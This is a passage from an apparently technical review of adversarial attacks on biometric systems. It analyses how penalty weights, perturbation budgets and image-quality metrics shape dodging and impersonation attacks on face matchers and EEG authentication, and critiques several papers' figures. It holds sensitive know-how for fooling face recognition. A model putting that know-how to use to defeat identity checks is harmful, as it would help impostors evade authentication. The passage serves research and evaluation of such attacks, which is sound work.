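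Dodging can depart from the linear model when the perturbation is small. When the attack compares the altered photograph with its own original, the score starts at its peak of 1 and at first falls with the square of the change. If a perturbation of norm r lowers the score by k·r², a penalty of λ·r² outweighs that drop whenever λ is greater than k, and the attack leaves the photograph unaltered. If λ is slightly below k, the perturbation grows until the score curve flattens out, which may be a large change. Lowering λ past k can therefore make the perturbation size and the score jump, whereas in the linear model they change smoothly.

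Clipping, rounding, cropping and resizing cause further departures. A gradient computed at the original image also becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

### A weight searched for each image

The C&W attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, avoids choosing one weight for all images. In its L2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · (attack loss)

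The attack loss is positive until the attack succeeds and stops falling after that. The constant c multiplies the attack loss, so a larger c weakens the distance penalty. Dividing the whole objective by c gives the distance a weight of 1/c.

Notation can hide this reversal. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition*, moved the C&W objective from class labels to biometric embeddings:

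‖δ‖ + λ · (cosine distance to the target's embedding)

Here λ is the weight on the attack, so raising it produces a stronger attack and more distortion, the opposite of its effect in the linear model above. The second term in the formula, "cos", could be mistaken for cosine similarity, but according to the paper's text it is a distance, so minimising it moves the altered image towards the target.

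To find c, the software runs the attack with one value, raises c if the attack fails or lowers it if the attack succeeds, and repeats this on the remaining interval. For the invented pairs, the search would settle near c = 6.7 for pair A and c = 15 for pair B. Both attacks would succeed at their minimum norms of 1.0 and 1.5, which no single penalty weight in the table achieves.

In an exactly linear matcher, any c above these values would give the same result, because the attack loss stops falling at the threshold and the distance term prevents any excess. In a real search, however, a very large c gives the distance term little influence, so the optimiser jumps well past the threshold and may settle on an unnecessarily large change. If c is too small, the optimiser never reaches the threshold. Searching for a suitable c adds computing time because each value needs its own run.

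A slightly stricter threshold or a round of JPEG compression can also undo an attack that stops exactly at the threshold. C&W therefore has a confidence setting that requires a margin beyond the threshold. In the linear model, adding a margin of 0.10 on pair B raises the required gain from 0.30 to 0.40 and the norm from 1.5 to 2.0, which lowers PSNR by 2.5 dB. C&W results with different margins are therefore not directly comparable, even if both success rates are nearly 100%.

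Xie and colleagues define a matcher's robustness by the minimum perturbation needed to cause a false match. For two people, they pair each image of one with each image of the other, find the smallest L2 change that produces a false match for each pair, and average the results. They then average over all pairs of people. As with RobFR's medians, any measured value is an upper limit on the true value.

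### A penalty with a free zone: AdvBiom

The AdvBiom generator learns its perturbations during training and produces one for a new face in a single pass. Deb and colleagues trained it to minimise the sum of three losses:

total loss = realism loss + 10 · identity loss + 1 · perturbation loss

The realism loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered photographs from real ones. For dodging, the identity loss is the cosine similarity between the original and the altered face, and for impersonation it is 1 minus the similarity to the target. (The training pseudocode in the paper has these two the wrong way round.) The perturbation loss is the average over the training photographs of

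max(ε, ‖δ‖₂)

The penalty stays at ε for any perturbation with a norm up to ε, so the generator can't lower it by shrinking the perturbation further. Above ε, the penalty equals the norm. With ε = 3, for example, norms of 0, 1 and 3 all give a penalty of 3, while norms of 4 and 5 give penalties of 4 and 5.

Deb and colleagues describe ε as the minimum perturbation and write that the norm must be at least ε. The formula does not enforce this minimum, because the penalty for an unaltered photograph is no higher than for one changed by exactly ε. It does stop the penalty from driving the perturbation to zero, which they report happens without ε. The identity loss then has to increase the perturbation from zero.

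The perturbation can also exceed ε, which is an upper limit in PGD. Beyond ε, each extra unit of norm adds 1 to the total loss, while a score change of 0.1 in the desired direction lowers it by 1 through the identity loss. Ignoring the realism loss, exceeding ε therefore reduces the total loss wherever an extra unit of norm moves the score by more than 0.1. The three losses apply only during training, so nothing checks the size of the perturbation when the finished generator alters a new face.

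Deb and colleagues set ε = 3 for dodging and ε = 8 for impersonation. They add the perturbation to pixels on a 0-to-1 scale in crops of 160 × 160 × 3 values, so these norms correspond to PSNRs of 39.3 and 30.8 dB. An impersonation attack can therefore change the typical pixel almost three times as much as a dodging attack before the penalty applies.

The trade-off curve for impersonation plots ASR and SSIM at different values of ε, which sets how large a perturbation can be before it is penalized. The penalty weight stays at 1. As ε grows, success rises and SSIM falls, and at large values the altered face may combine features of the attacker and the target. Each point on the curve needs its own training run because ε acts only during training.

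The closest test of the weight is a version of AdvBiom trained without the perturbation loss, which is equivalent to a weight of 0. The perturbations were then unbounded and image quality suffered, even with the discriminator in place. Removing the discriminator instead introduced visible artifacts. Deb and colleagues show only example faces from these variants, so the size of each effect is unknown, but apparently neither the discriminator nor the perturbation loss can replace the other.

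### A face attack with and without the penalty

Some issuing authorities may hide a digital watermark in an identity photograph to verify its origin later. Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues (2026), in *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity*, tested whether an attacker could make such a photograph fail face recognition while leaving the watermark readable. The attacker had full access to the matcher but no access to the watermarking software.

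Their attack combines a hard L2 budget with a distance penalty. It minimises

max(0, score − γ) + λ · (mean squared pixel change)

where the score compares the altered photograph with another photograph of the same person, and γ is a target score. Once the score falls below γ, the first term is zero and only the distance penalty remains. The main results use λ = 0 and λ = 1. The table gives those for ArcFace and FaceSigns, one of two watermarking methods, on 158 people from the Chicago Face Database at a FAR of 0.1%. The second column is calculated from the budget and the image size of 256 × 256 × 3 values.

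| L2 budget | PSNR if the attack uses the full budget | PSNR, λ = 0 | PSNR, λ = 1 | ASR, λ = 0 | ASR, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 dB | 59.0 dB | 59.0 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 52.9 dB | 52.9 dB | 52.9 dB | 36.7% | 69.6% |
| 2.0 | 46.9 dB | 47.0 dB | 49.4 dB | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| 3.0 | 43.4 dB | 44.7 dB | 49.1 dB | 100.0% | 99.4% |

At a budget of 3, the penalty raised PSNR by 4.4 dB, with one fewer successful attack out of 158. The penalised attack's perturbation barely grew when the budget rose from 2 to 3, so the objective, and no longer the budget, determined its size. At the two small budgets, both versions used the full budget, and their PSNRs are identical.

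The rise in success at a budget of 1, from 36.7% to 69.6%, can't be attributed to the penalty, because the penalised version also took 180 steps instead of 80, and each step was 2.7 times as large relative to the budget. A penalty on size does not make a perturbation of the same size more effective, so the longer search is the more likely cause. A run with λ = 0 and 180 of the larger steps would settle the question, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

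The formulas also suggest that the value of λ hardly mattered. Because the penalty uses the mean over 196,608 values, its gradient at a norm of 2 is only about 0.00002. If the score falls by 0.2 over that distance, the average gradient of the attack term is 0.1, thousands of times larger. The penalty thus has almost no influence on the direction of a step while the score is above γ. Below γ, only the penalty is left, and the software rescales even a tiny gradient to a full-length step, assuming the constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero is smaller still. The attack would then alternate between pushing the score down to γ and shrinking the perturbation until the score rises again. On this reading, λ = 0.1 or λ = 10 would have given much the same results as λ = 1.

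Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues also tested a spectral penalty, which penalizes fine detail more than broad, smooth changes. It made little difference to PSNR but helped preserve the second watermark, StegaFormer, which hides far more data in each image. At a budget of 2 against ArcFace, the share of watermark bits recovered correctly rose from 89.5% with no penalty to 93.6% with the distance penalty and 94.5% with both. PSNR was 46.9, 48.7 and 48.6 dB respectively. A penalty can thus steer an attack away from a particular kind of change, with a benefit that PSNR does not measure. The FaceSigns watermark, which was already more than 99% readable, did not become more readable and sometimes became slightly less so.

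Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues compute PSNR against the watermarked photograph, so it measures only the distortion added by the attack. Embedding the FaceSigns watermark had already reduced PSNR to about 32 dB relative to the clean photograph, so the watermark altered the pictures far more than the attack did.

### When small failures earn a reward

A penalty can also guide the choice between different kinds of change. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) attacked systems that recognise people from EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Their attacker alters one person's recording so that the system accepts it as someone else's. The attacker sees only whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt.

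The attack software has eight kinds of alteration available, such as adding noise, mixing in another recording or copying part of one electrode's signal into another. Over 1,000 attempts per session, it increasingly favours the kinds with the highest average reward:

reward = (1 − λ) · accepted + λ · (1 − relative change)

"Accepted" is 1 or 0, and the relative change is the norm of the alteration divided by the norm of the recording. With λ = 0, the objective depends only on acceptance. The main experiments used λ = 0.3.

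Tapal and Bagley repeated the attack with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on eight sets of recordings. The share of altered recordings that the system accepted, which they call the adversarial FAR, changed by at most 0.073. The largest change was on the Won dataset, recorded while volunteers watched characters flash on a screen, where the share fell from 0.188 to 0.115. Each value of λ had its own random seed, and two runs on Won, both with λ at 0.3, gave 0.126 and 0.162, so about half of the largest change could be chance.

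The weight λ had a clearer effect on the choice of alteration. On eyes-open resting recordings from the Wang dataset, mixing in another person's recording scored best at λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. At 0.3 and 0.5, coupling two electrodes scored best because it was accepted almost as often and changed the signal less. Acceptance fell only from 0.800 to 0.776. The software can respond to λ mainly by switching to another kind of alteration, so the success rate barely changes when two kinds work about equally well.

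Like any sum of this type, the reward has the weakness that a failed attempt still earns points for being small. At λ = 0.3, an alteration with a relative change of 20% loses 0.06 points for size, so it must raise the chance of acceptance by almost 9 percentage points to make up for the loss. On Won, the system already accepted 11.1% of unaltered recordings from the wrong person. Submitting them untouched would have earned an average reward of 0.38, more than the 0.36 of the best alteration, but the software did not have that option.

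On the resting-state recordings, the system accepted between 81% and 90% of unaltered impostors, and the attack lowered that share on all four sets. Tapal and Bagley note this and conclude that resting-state EEG is unsuitable for authentication even without an attack. On these recordings, the penalty weight λ therefore controls how far the attack lowers an already high acceptance rate.

The strength of each alteration is another confounder. On resting-state recordings, Gaussian noise received an average reward of 0.000, which under the formula means the noise was at least as large as the signal. On the Cho dataset, where volunteers imagined moving their hands, a related kind of noise received 0.300 without a single acceptance, so it barely changed the signal. The apparent preference for one kind of alteration may partly reflect how strong the software made each one.

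### Why a heavier penalty can appear to help

For one image and an exact search, a heavier penalty can never strengthen the attack. This holds without any assumption of linearity. Let A be the attack term and S the size of the change, whatever norm measures it. Suppose the best perturbation at weight λ₁ has values A₁ and S₁, and the best at a heavier weight λ₂ has A₂ and S₂. Since each is the best at its own weight,

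A₁ − λ₁S₁ ≥ A₂ − λ₁S₂

A₂ − λ₂S₂ ≥ A₁ − λ₂S₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling A₁ and A₂ leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) · (S₁ − S₂) ≥ 0

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, S₂ can't be larger than S₁. The first inequality then implies that A₂ can't be larger than A₁ either. If a paper reports that a heavier penalty made an attack succeed more often, the cause must be something outside this argument.

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, report such a result for ordinary pictures. They attacked a classifier trained on the small CIFAR-10 images and could see only the probabilities it assigned to each class. They used seven general-purpose optimisers, each with a population of 500 candidate perturbations, to search for misclassifications. The objective was the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability minus a penalty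 on the L2 norm, within a hard L∞ budget. The table shows success rates for four of the optimisers at a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Optimiser | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | 24.7% | 61.0% | 81.8% | 52.0% | 33.8% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 40.3% | 57.1% | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 1.3% | 32.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
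| INFO | 26.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% | 20.8% |

Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that a moderate weight helps most optimisers by pulling the population towards small perturbations that change the decision. The sizes they report don't fit that explanation well. When the weight rose from 0 to 0.1, the RMSE of successful perturbations stayed near 0.057 (on the 0-to-1 scale) for the evolutionary algorithm and grew from 0.034 to 0.089 for the grey wolf optimiser.

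A failure of the search at weight 0 explains the results better. Without a penalty, every optimiser that succeeded on CIFAR-10 did so at the first count, which suggests that the successes came from lucky initial guesses rather than from the search. The RMSE is also consistent with this, since random values between −0.1 and 0.1 have an RMSE of 0.058. At a budget of 0.2, the evolutionary algorithm reached an average objective of 1.69 without a penalty and 2.63 with a weight of 0.1, after the penalty was subtracted. The images found with the penalty would therefore have scored above 2.63 on the unpenalised objective, and a working search without a penalty should have found images at least as good.

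The search also failed when the penalty weight was large. At a weight of 100 and a budget of 0.1, the evolutionary algorithm's average objective was about −290, far worse than leaving the image unaltered, which incurs no penalty and can't score below 0. The successful perturbations were only 9% smaller than with no penalty, whereas the linear model predicts a thousandfold reduction between weights of 0.1 and 100. The software probably penalised the plain norm, although the published formula squares it. At a budget of 0.01 and a weight of 100, a typical perturbation had a norm of 0.29, which gives a penalty of 29 with the plain norm and 8 with the squared norm. The reported objective is −28.9.

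Zarzecki and Arabas aimed to compare optimisers at default settings, and the failures are informative for that comparison. On distance penalties, the results mainly show that a penalty can change how a search moves. The perturbations were also far from invisible, with an RMSE of 0.057, equivalent to a PSNR of 24.9 dB.

Even an exact search would leave some exceptions, because the argument covers only the attack term that the software optimises, and many papers measure success on something else. If the attacker prepares images on a substitute matcher, a heavier penalty can't raise the score gain on the substitute, but the target's score might rise or fall. The same can happen when cropping, compression or rounding comes between the attack term and the measured outcome.

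A generator such as AdvBiom adds another exception, because training optimises an average over many faces, while ASR depends on how many faces cross a threshold. Suppose two faces each need a score gain of 0.3. With a light penalty, training might produce gains of 0.9 and 0.2, an average of 0.55 with one success. With a heavier penalty, it might produce gains of 0.4 and 0.4, an average of 0.4 with two successes. The heavier penalty would then raise ASR even though it lowers the average gain.

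For attacks on single images, evaluators can check for a failed search with little extra work. They can start a run with the lighter penalty from the images found with the heavier one and keep the best result. If the lighter-penalty run now succeeds as often as the heavier-penalty run, the original difference in success rate came from the search.

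## Face recognition: added noise, generated masks and diffusion edits

Plain noise attacks on face matchers scatter small errors over an otherwise unchanged face. A trained generator can place stronger changes around the eyes and nose, and a diffusion model can redraw parts of the face. An SSIM of 0.95 may therefore result from faint grain, a darkened eyebrow or a different jaw.

### AdvBiom against plain noise

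In 2023, Deb and colleagues trained the AdvBiom generator against FaceNet and compared it with three older dodging attacks at a FAR of 0.1%. FGSM and PGD add noise to every pixel, while GFLM moves facial landmarks and warps the face to fit.

| Dodging attack | SSIM | FaceNet | ArcFace | Commercial matcher A | Commercial matcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBiom | 0.95 | 99.7% | 64.5% | 83.0% | 60.7% |
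| GFLM | 0.82 | 23.3% | 3.4% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| PGD | 0.29 | 99.7% | 33.3% | 18.7% | 1.5% |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 100.0% | 35.3% | 32.5% | 18.8% |

The finding that AdvBiom transfers better than plain noise holds despite the unequal distortion. Success rates at such unequal distortion usually prove little, because an attack that changes the image more should succeed more often, but AdvBiom distorts the image least and still has the highest success rate on ArcFace and both commercial matchers, none of which it used in training. A smaller budget would raise PGD's SSIM but is unlikely to raise its 33.3% success rate on ArcFace.

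The FaceNet results are much weaker evidence. AdvBiom, PGD and FGSM all dodge FaceNet almost every time, so PGD was allowed a far larger perturbation than it needed. By the SSIM formula, random noise must reach an RMSE of about 16 to lower the SSIM of smooth skin with a standard deviation of 5 to 0.29. In the RobFR benchmark, a similar many-step attack dodges FaceNet half the time with changes of only 1.17. PGD's SSIM of 0.29 is therefore mostly a result of its settings.

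The comparison also depends on which attacks it includes. Deb and colleagues mention attacks designed to transfer, for example by adding momentum or varying the input, but include none of them in their dodging table.

SSIM also favours the kind of change AdvBiom makes. Deb and colleagues show masks with changes above 0.40 around the eyebrows, eyes and nose. If that figure is on the 0-to-1 scale, it is more than 100 brightness levels. For dodging, AdvBiom starts penalizing perturbations at an L2 norm of 3, and a perturbation of that size can change at most 56 of 76,800 values by that much. Averaging over the whole image mostly hides such changes, but a viewer might notice them, since people in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed changes around a cat's eyes much sooner than scattered ones.

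For impersonation, AdvBiom's success rate was between 19.9% and 24.3% on all five matchers tested, at an SSIM of 0.92. PGD reached 76.8% on FaceNet at an SSIM of 0.77, but only 1.8% to 19.5% on the other four. On FaceNet, PGD succeeded more often but distorted the images more, so determining which attack is stronger would require PGD's success rate at an SSIM of 0.92.

AdvBiom impersonated people no more often on FaceNet, the matcher it was trained against, than on matchers not used in training, so poor transfer doesn't explain its low impersonation rate. More likely causes are the penalty on large changes and the fact that the generator produces each image in a single pass. That pass takes 0.01 seconds, while PGD, which runs a separate search for every face, takes 11.74 seconds.

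### What extra distortion buys

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, limited each of six impersonation attacks to changing any pixel value by at most 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 7.65 brightness levels. This limit guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.5 dB. All six attacks had full access to the matcher, CurricularFace. Wang and colleagues measured success against the target photograph used in the attack and against other photographs of the same person. The second test represents an attacker who doesn't know which picture is on file.

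| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | ASR, same photograph | ASR, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 10.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.997 | 0.0004 | 100% | 11.3% |
| PGD | 0.916 | 0.013 | 100% | 16.5% |
| FGSM | 0.821 | 0.084 | 59.6% | 22.6% |
| SGADV | 0.879 | 0.041 | 100% | 94.9% |
| MTADV | 0.879 | 0.041 | 100% | 94.9% |

C&W and DeepFool search for a nearby image that the matcher accepts, and they barely alter the photograph. But they stop as soon as the score passes the threshold. In cosine terms, the threshold is 0.144 and C&W's average score is 0.145. Most of these attacks fail against a different photograph of the target, because its embedding is slightly different. The remaining success rate of 10.8% is not far above the 4.4% rate at which the matcher accepts unaltered strangers at this lenient threshold.

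Wang and colleagues' proposed attack, MTADV, and their earlier SGADV continue until the score stops improving. The additional distortion gives a margin above the threshold. MTADV's average score is 0.84, so its images still pass when compared with a different photograph. A large change does not guarantee this margin, since FGSM alters the image most by both metrics and has the lowest success rate against the photograph it used.

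Wang and colleagues also varied MTADV's budget. Very small budgets sharply reduced the success rate, and large ones sharply increased computing time. From example images, they judged the changes negligible up to 0.03 and clearly visible above 0.05, where the minimum PSNR is 26.0 dB. They chose 0.03 as a compromise. Their text gives an LPIPS below 0.01 for this setting, but their tables list 0.041 to 0.098 for three matchers. Another passage gives the LPIPS limit as 0.1, so 0.01 is probably a misprint.

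With a fixed perturbation budget, a harder goal lowers an attack's success rate rather than increasing distortion. When MTADV had to make one image match two people, SSIM on CurricularFace stayed at 0.88, but success against other photographs fell from 94.9% to 91.8%. On FaceNet, that success rate fell from 98.7% to 88.5%.

Image size also affects the success rate. For the two-person attack on FaceNet, success rose from 81.3% with source images of 112 by 112 pixels to 89.5% at 250 by 250, then levelled off. The limit per value and the minimum PSNR were the same at every size, but a larger image has more values to change. Two studies with the same L∞ budget can therefore allow different amounts of total change if their image sizes differ.

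### Similarity to two people

An impersonation image normally has to match only the target. In *AdvFaceGAN*, Huang (2025) considers a photograph that someone submits to a staff face database, where it must also match the person it shows. Huang therefore reports two success rates, one for matching the target and one for matching both people.

The generator has a perturbation penalty like AdvBiom's, which stays constant until the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds a chosen limit, here 5. Huang then added a penalty that applies only when SSIM is below 0.92, and an identity term that rewards similarity to the source, the person in the original photograph. The table gives results on FaceNet at a threshold of 0.421, which corresponds to a FAR of 0.1%.

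| Added terms | PSNR | SSIM | Score with target | Score with source | Matches target | Matches both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.3 dB | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.387 | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| SSIM penalty | 32.4 dB | 0.945 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 75.5% | 39.3% |
| Source identity | 31.5 dB | 0.927 | 0.534 | 0.478 | 75.5% | 42.3% |
| Both | 32.6 dB | 0.946 | 0.510 | 0.518 | 70.6% | 43.9% |

Without the SSIM penalty, the source identity term lowered the target score by 0.027 and raised the source score by 0.091, about three times as much. The SSIM penalty had a similar effect, although it contains no identity term, because keeping the image closer to the original also kept the face closer to the source identity.

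Huang's figures show where a flat penalty leaves the perturbation. The mean squared error in the first row is 43.3, which corresponds to an L2 norm of 5.0, exactly the size at which the penalty begins. The generator used all the change that cost nothing and no more. With both terms added, the norm fell to 4.4. (The reported PSNRs are 0.3 to 0.4 dB lower than these errors imply, perhaps because the software used a peak slightly below 255.)

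Huang also trained generators with different allowances for how large a perturbation could be before it was penalised. At an allowance of 1, the altered faces mostly scored closer to the source, and at 8 closer to the target. The average source and target scores crossed near 4 on most matchers. As the allowance grew, success against the target levelled off at about 5, while success against both people rose and then fell. When Huang removed the perturbation penalty, the SSIM penalty and the source term together, the generator replaced the source face with the target's.

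To compare AdvFaceGAN with other attacks, Huang tuned FGSM and its momentum variant to an L2 norm of about 4.6, close to AdvFaceGAN's. This is fairer than comparing attacks with SSIMs of 0.95 and 0.29. But Huang ran Sibling-Attack with its published settings, which gave an L2 norm of about 10.9. On these 112-by-112 crops, that is a PSNR of 25.0 dB, about 7 dB lower than AdvFaceGAN's.

### Patches that blend in

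An adversarial patch confines the attack to one region, usually without limiting how much the pixels there can change. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tried to make such a patch hard to see. Their method looks for a region that strongly affects the network's output and has enough texture to hide changes. It then penalises changes more heavily where people would notice them, and adjusts each pixel's three colour channels together to limit shifts in hue.

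The patches measured 84 by 84 pixels in 224 by 224 pictures, or 14% of the area. Dutta and Zhang report SSIM and LPIPS for the patch region only. The table shows their results for faces with a ResNet-50 network, plus an estimate of each attack's whole-picture SSIM if the area outside the patch scored 1.

| Attack | ASR | LPIPS, patch | SSIM, patch | SSIM, whole picture (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
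| Google Patch | 97.7% | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| LaVAN | 99.0% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| GDPA | 99.1% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Masked PGD, budget 16 | 67.1% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| IAP | 94.5% | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A Google Patch looks nothing like the skin it covers, yet its estimated whole-picture SSIM is 0.86. MTADV's faint noise has almost the same SSIM on FaceNet, 0.855. Measuring only the altered region avoids this problem for patches, but their scores then can't be compared with those of attacks that change the whole face.

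IAP had a higher success rate than masked PGD, and its patches were less visible. Compared with the more conspicuous patches, its success rate on ResNet-50 was a few points lower, but the visible change was much smaller. On three other networks, its success rate was 98% to 99%. A heavier visibility penalty made the patches harder to see and slightly lowered the success rate, but a very heavy one destabilised the search and worsened both visibility and success.

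Dutta and Zhang showed 20 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and an altered version, to 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants could pick the altered picture or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They correctly picked the altered picture in 4.2% of cases for IAP and 94.5% for masked PGD. This is unusually direct evidence that IAP's changes are hard to see, since viewers had the clean version beside the altered one.

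The success rates do not apply to face verification, because the tested network chose the most likely identity from a fixed list. It had no threshold for comparing two photographs, so there was no FAR to set. Dutta and Zhang also had full access to the network.

### Faces redrawn by a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Stable Diffusion, which Ahmadieh and Karimian used for both of their 2026 attacks, compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. A network removes noise from the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

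The attack software adds noise to the face's latent (its compressed encoding), uses a diffusion network to remove the noise, and decodes the result into a new face. The noise hides some of the original detail, so the network redraws it. The software adjusts a small set of added network weights, which steer the redrawing, until substitute face matchers identify the new face as the target. Pores and hairs can look natural even when they have moved from their original positions.

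Adv-TGD, published in June 2026, redraws only a masked part of the face and blends it back into the original photograph. DiffAttack, published in July, redraws the whole photograph. In both papers, Ahmadieh and Karimian took 1,000 source faces each from FFHQ and CelebA-HQ and assigned each face to one of five targets. They tested the attacks on each of four matchers at a nominal FAR of 1%, using the other three as substitutes.

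| Matcher and collection | Unaltered photographs | DiffAttack | Adv-TGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152, FFHQ | 3.20% | 87.72% | 88.80% |
| IRSE50, FFHQ | 2.20% | 93.45% | 94.60% |
| FaceNet, FFHQ | 2.10% | 62.63% | 63.40% |
| MobileFace, FFHQ | 4.90% | 94.24% | 95.40% |
| IR152, CelebA-HQ | 2.10% | 89.50% | 90.60% |
| IRSE50, CelebA-HQ | 5.61% | 93.65% | 94.80% |
| FaceNet, CelebA-HQ | 0.80% | 62.63% | 63.40% |
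| MobileFace, CelebA-HQ | 13.60% | 95.03% | 96.20% |
| Average | 4.31% | 84.86% | 85.90% |

At a true FAR of 1%, about 1% of the unaltered photographs should match their targets. On average, 4.3% did, and the share was 13.6% for MobileFace on CelebA-HQ. With only five targets per collection, one or two faces that resemble many others could raise the share. Thresholds taken from differently cropped photographs, a fault that Parlayıcı and colleagues found in much of this literature, could also raise it. In either case, it was easier for an attack to match its target than the stated FAR suggests.

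A more serious problem is that each of the eight rates in the DiffAttack column equals the corresponding Adv-TGD rate multiplied by 0.98785, to two decimal places. Separate experiments with two attacks would almost never produce this pattern. A rate measured over 1,000 pairs should also be a multiple of 0.1%, which is true of all of Adv-TGD's rates but only one of DiffAttack's. Until someone explains the pattern, DiffAttack's success rates should not count as independent measurements.

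### Why the metrics rank the attacks differently

Ahmadieh and Karimian compare image quality across attacks in both papers. They report the same FID and SSIM figures for the five earlier attacks in each, but some of the PSNR values differ.

| Attack | Kind of change | SSIM | FID | PSNR in *Adv-TGD* | PSNR in *DiffAttack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | Added noise | 0.924 | 38.73 | 33.21 dB | 33.21 dB |
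| DiffAM | Makeup | 0.886 | 26.10 | 20.53 dB | 20.53 dB |
| Adv-Diffusion | Redrawn face | 0.805 | 22.58 | 27.85 dB | 28.85 dB |
| Adv-CPG | Generated portrait | 0.897 | 26.07 | 28.23 dB | 29.99 dB |
| DiffAIM | Redrawn face | 0.739 | 23.23 | 24.39 dB | 25.39 dB |
| Adv-TGD | Redrawn face, blended back | 0.981 | 25.90 | 28.18 dB | – |
| DiffAttack | Redrawn picture | 0.961 | 27.58 | – | 24.54 dB |

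TIP-IM has the best PSNR and the worst FID. Its noise changes a typical pixel value by only about 5.6 levels, so the squared error is small and the PSNR is high. But every altered photograph has a fine grain that ordinary portraits lack. The grain probably shifts the features of all the photographs in the same direction, and FID measures that shift.

**DiffAM** has the worst PSNR by almost 4 dB but a higher SSIM than Adv-Diffusion. Makeup recolours large areas but leaves the edges of the eyes and mouth in place. Brightening every pixel by 24 levels would give the same PSNR as DiffAM, 20.5 dB, but on skin with an average brightness of 150 the SSIM would be about 0.99. If the software computes SSIM on brightness alone, a change of hue lowers it even less. Ahmadieh and Karimian describe heavy purple tones in one DiffAM example, a kind of change that would have little effect on SSIM.

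**Adv-Diffusion** shows the reverse. Its typical pixel error is less than half of DiffAM's, but its SSIM is lower, and its FID is the best in the table. A redrawn strand of hair may have the right colour and sharpness but lie a few pixels from the original strand. SSIM compares the two pictures location by location, so this shift lowers it considerably. FID compares whole sets of pictures rather than individual pairs, so a plausible strand in the wrong place barely raises it.

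Adv-TGD has nearly the same PSNR as Adv-CPG but a much higher SSIM (0.981 versus 0.897). Blending can explain part of the gap, because it keeps the background of the original photograph, which scores close to 1. Ahmadieh and Karimian found that Adv-TGD mainly makes broad, smooth changes, such as a new jawline or different shading, which lower SSIM less than displaced fine texture does.

Blending can't fully explain Adv-TGD's high SSIM. A version that redraws the full picture still had an SSIM of 0.958, with a PSNR of only 23.5 dB. Adv-Diffusion also redraws faces with a diffusion model and has a smaller pixel error, yet its SSIM is 0.805. Differences in resolution, window size or pixel scale could explain part of this difference in SSIM.

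The PSNR changes between the papers also affect the ranking. In the June figures, Adv-TGD has a higher PSNR than Adv-Diffusion and almost ties with Adv-CPG, but in the July figures it has a lower PSNR than both. The July PSNRs are exactly 1.00 dB higher for Adv-Diffusion and DiffAIM and 1.76 dB higher for Adv-CPG, while the SSIM and FID of these methods are unchanged. New images or a new calculation would probably have changed all three metrics, so a copying error in one of the tables is more likely.

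### What the mask changes

Ahmadieh and Karimian tested four ways of restricting Adv-TGD's edits, using a random subset of CelebA-HQ and the IR152 matcher.

| Area that the attack may redraw | ASR | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that most affect the matchers | 77.5% | 28.83 dB | 0.984 |
| Outline of the face | 87.5% | 25.29 dB | 0.968 |
| Both of these combined | 91.0% | 28.18 dB | 0.979 |
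| Whole picture | 88.5% | 23.54 dB | 0.958 |

Switching the mask from the most influential pixels to the outline of the face lowers PSNR by 3.5 dB and raises the success rate by 10 points. The combined mask breaks this pattern. It covers at least as much area as the outline alone, but its PSNR is 2.9 dB higher, so a smaller altered area can't explain the difference. The search with that mask must have made weaker changes inside the face, or the final blending must have removed more of them.

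Redrawing the whole picture also gave a lower success rate than the combined mask, although it allows every edit that the mask allows. The success rates in the table are for a matcher that the search did not use, so extra changes that improve the substitute scores may not raise them.

### Limits in latent space

Some attacks that use diffusion models or other generators limit the size of the change in the latent, or in a similar internal code, rather than in the pixels. The decoder that turns this code into an image can amplify some changes far more than others.

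Suppose a decoder turns a latent change of norm 1 into a pixel change of norm 0.5 in one direction and 8 in another. On a 112 × 112 × 3 face crop with pixel values from 0 to 1, the first change has a PSNR of 51.8 dB and the second 27.7 dB. A latent budget therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum PSNR unless the decoder's largest amplification within that budget is known, and this is difficult to find for a deep network.

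Compressing a photograph and decoding it again loses some detail, so the decoded face differs slightly from the original even when the latent budget is zero. An evaluator can measure this loss separately by passing the original through the encoder and decoder. Otherwise, the reported distortion combines the attack's changes with the compression loss.

Ahmadieh and Karimian include a pixel limit in their definition of DiffAttack's task, but the loss their software minimises contains only identity terms. The amount of noise they add to the latent and the length of the search limit the edit informally. They note that too little noise restricts how far the face can change, and too much destroys its structure. Neither setting fixes a maximum pixel change, so PSNR only measures the distortion afterwards.

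The same attack can produce very different images with different generators. Ahmadieh and Karimian ran Adv-TGD with two versions of Stable Diffusion and with FLUX.1, a newer model that needed a different training objective and a mask applied to pixels.

| Generator | ASR | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
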